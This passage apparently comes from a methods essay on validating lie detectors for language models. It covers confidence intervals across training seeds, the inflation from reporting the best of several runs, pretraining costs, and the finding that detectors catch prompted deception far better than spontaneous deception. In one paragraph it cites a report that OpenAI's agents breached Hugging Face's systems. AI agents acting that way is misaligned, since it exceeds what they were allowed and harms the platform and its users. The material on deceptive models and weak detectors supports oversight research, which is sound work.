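The calculation assumes normally distributed scores, which is doubtful this close to the maximum of 1. One remedy is to convert each AUROC to $\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, which has no upper limit, calculate the interval on that scale and convert back. The three scores become 2.59, 2.54 and 3.01, and the lower end of the interval falls from 0.985 to about 0.92. With so few runs, the interval depends heavily on the choice of scale. Both intervals apply only to new seeds of the same fine-tune and the same exam questions.

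### The best of several seeds

Reporting the best of $k$ runs inflates a result even if every individual score is correct. If scores are normally distributed, the expected maximum is more standard deviations above the mean as $k$ grows. The last column assumes a mean AUROC of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.03.

| Runs tried | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Expected best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
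| 1 | 0 | 0.850 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.896 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.925 |

The best run's excess over the average can come from real differences between the runs, noise in the test, or both. If each accounts for half of the variance, the best of ten runs would score 0.896 in the report but about 0.873 on a fresh test of the same model. A newly trained model would average 0.850.

Bethard considers it legitimate to pick the best seed if the choice is based on validation data. The chosen model's test score is then a fair estimate of that model's performance, but not of the next run's. For the Gemini probes, picking the best seed on validation data gave less than half the gain that picking it on test data appeared to give.

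Choosing the best of several probe recipes inflates results in the same way. Natarajan and colleagues chose their best all-round probe using 150 samples that they then set aside. For their results on each dataset, they ran every probe and reported the best one. They call this an oracle, meaning a benchmark that assumes the best probe is already known. An evaluation that reports a maximum should label it as clearly and include the number of runs or probes compared.

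### The cost of repeating training

Pretraining is the expensive part. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, considered training their suite of open models with several seeds and decided against it, because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. If that means 25 models of each of the eight sizes, it comes to roughly $2.94 per GPU-hour. Applying this rate to their published training times gives a rough price list:

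| Model size | GPU-hours per run | One run | 10 runs | 59 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 2,540 | $7,500 | $75,000 | $440,000 |
| 1.4 billion | 7,120 | $21,000 | $210,000 | $1.2 million |
| 6.9 billion | 33,500 | $98,000 | $980,000 | $5.8 million |
| 12 billion | 72,300 | $213,000 | $2.1 million | $12.5 million |

The table uses 2023 prices and hardware, and the largest current models cost far more to train than any model in it. Even after 25 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, pretrained a 51-million-parameter model with six seeds and found that each one used different attention heads for the same retrieval task. Xu notes that such tests would be prohibitively expensive for models with about a billion parameters or more.

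Most developers can therefore repeat only fine-tuning. Suppose they fine-tune $m$ times from one base model. The variance of the average, as an estimate for models from any pretraining run, is

$$\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ft}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ex}}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2$ is the variance between pretraining runs and $\sigma_{\text{ft}}^2$ the variance between fine-tunes of one base. The first term never shrinks, so a hundred fine-tunes still count as one pretraining run. That is no reason to give up on fine-tuning seeds. It is a reason to match the claim to the runs:

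| What the developer repeated | Claim that success would support |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The detector works on this model and these kinds of lie |
| Probe fitting, on resampled data | The result doesn't depend on one training sample |
| Fine-tuning, new seeds | It should work on further fine-tunes of this base with this data |
| Fine-tuning, new seeds and new data | It should work on further fine-tunes of this base of the kinds tested |
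| Pretraining, small models | The training procedure gives stable results at that size |
| Pretraining, full size | The training procedure gives stable results at the size in use |

A developer could also estimate the missing variance from other models. Nadaf had several seeds for some fine-tunes and one for others, so he pooled the variance from the repeated fine-tunes and used it to widen the intervals for the rest. Similarly, a developer could use small models to get a provisional $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ for a large one. This assumes that seeds matter equally at both sizes, which the evidence from *PolyPythias* and related work doesn't settle, but it is better than assuming a variance of zero.

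Outside auditors are less able than developers to test a detector across runs. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face was done by three researchers over six days, and they couldn't query the main model involved. Auditors with that kind of access won't be able to retrain models, so they would depend on the developer to keep its earlier runs and fine-tunes and let them test the detector on those too.

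### The objection that only one model is deployed

A developer might object that the detector's performance on undeployed runs doesn't matter, because users will only ever deal with one model.

If the developer has labelled examples of the relevant lies from that very model, the objection is right. The claim is then about that one model, so the variance between runs drops out of the formula. With 1,000 examples and the figures used above, the standard error is just under 0.01, and testing other seeds would not reduce it. The money would be better spent on testing more kinds of lie.

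Those labels are hard to get. Labelled lies usually come from a model that was told to lie, and a detector may handle these much better than unprompted lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* separates the two. On both Llama models, the detector distinguished prompted deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely detected spontaneous deception. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive test responses were spontaneous, and only 122 of the larger model's 2,928.

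So few cases hardly affect the overall score. When all deceptive responses are compared with the same truthful ones, the overall AUROC is the average over the two kinds of deception, weighted by their numbers. If the AUROC were 0.99 for prompted and 0.55 for spontaneous deception, the smaller model's overall figure would be

$$0.909 \times 0.99 + 0.091 \times 0.55 \approx 0.95$$

A developer could test a detector on thousands of labelled examples from the deployed model and get an excellent score, but still not know whether it works on the lies that matter.

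Without suitable labels for the deployed model, the developer can validate the detector only on other models. The deployed model then counts as a new run, so the prediction interval applies to it. That interval is a best case, because it covers new seeds of the tested procedure but not the change from trained or prompted lies to strategic ones, which testing more seeds can't account for.

How much a detector's consistency across runs matters depends on what the detector is used for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors can contribute to a larger set of auditing tools, from a strong hope, that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. Under the weak hope, a detector that fails on some runs may still be useful, since other tools might catch what it misses. A safety argument that relies on the strong hope needs either good labels from the deployed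 model or evidence from many runs, and it needs them again after every update that changes the weights.
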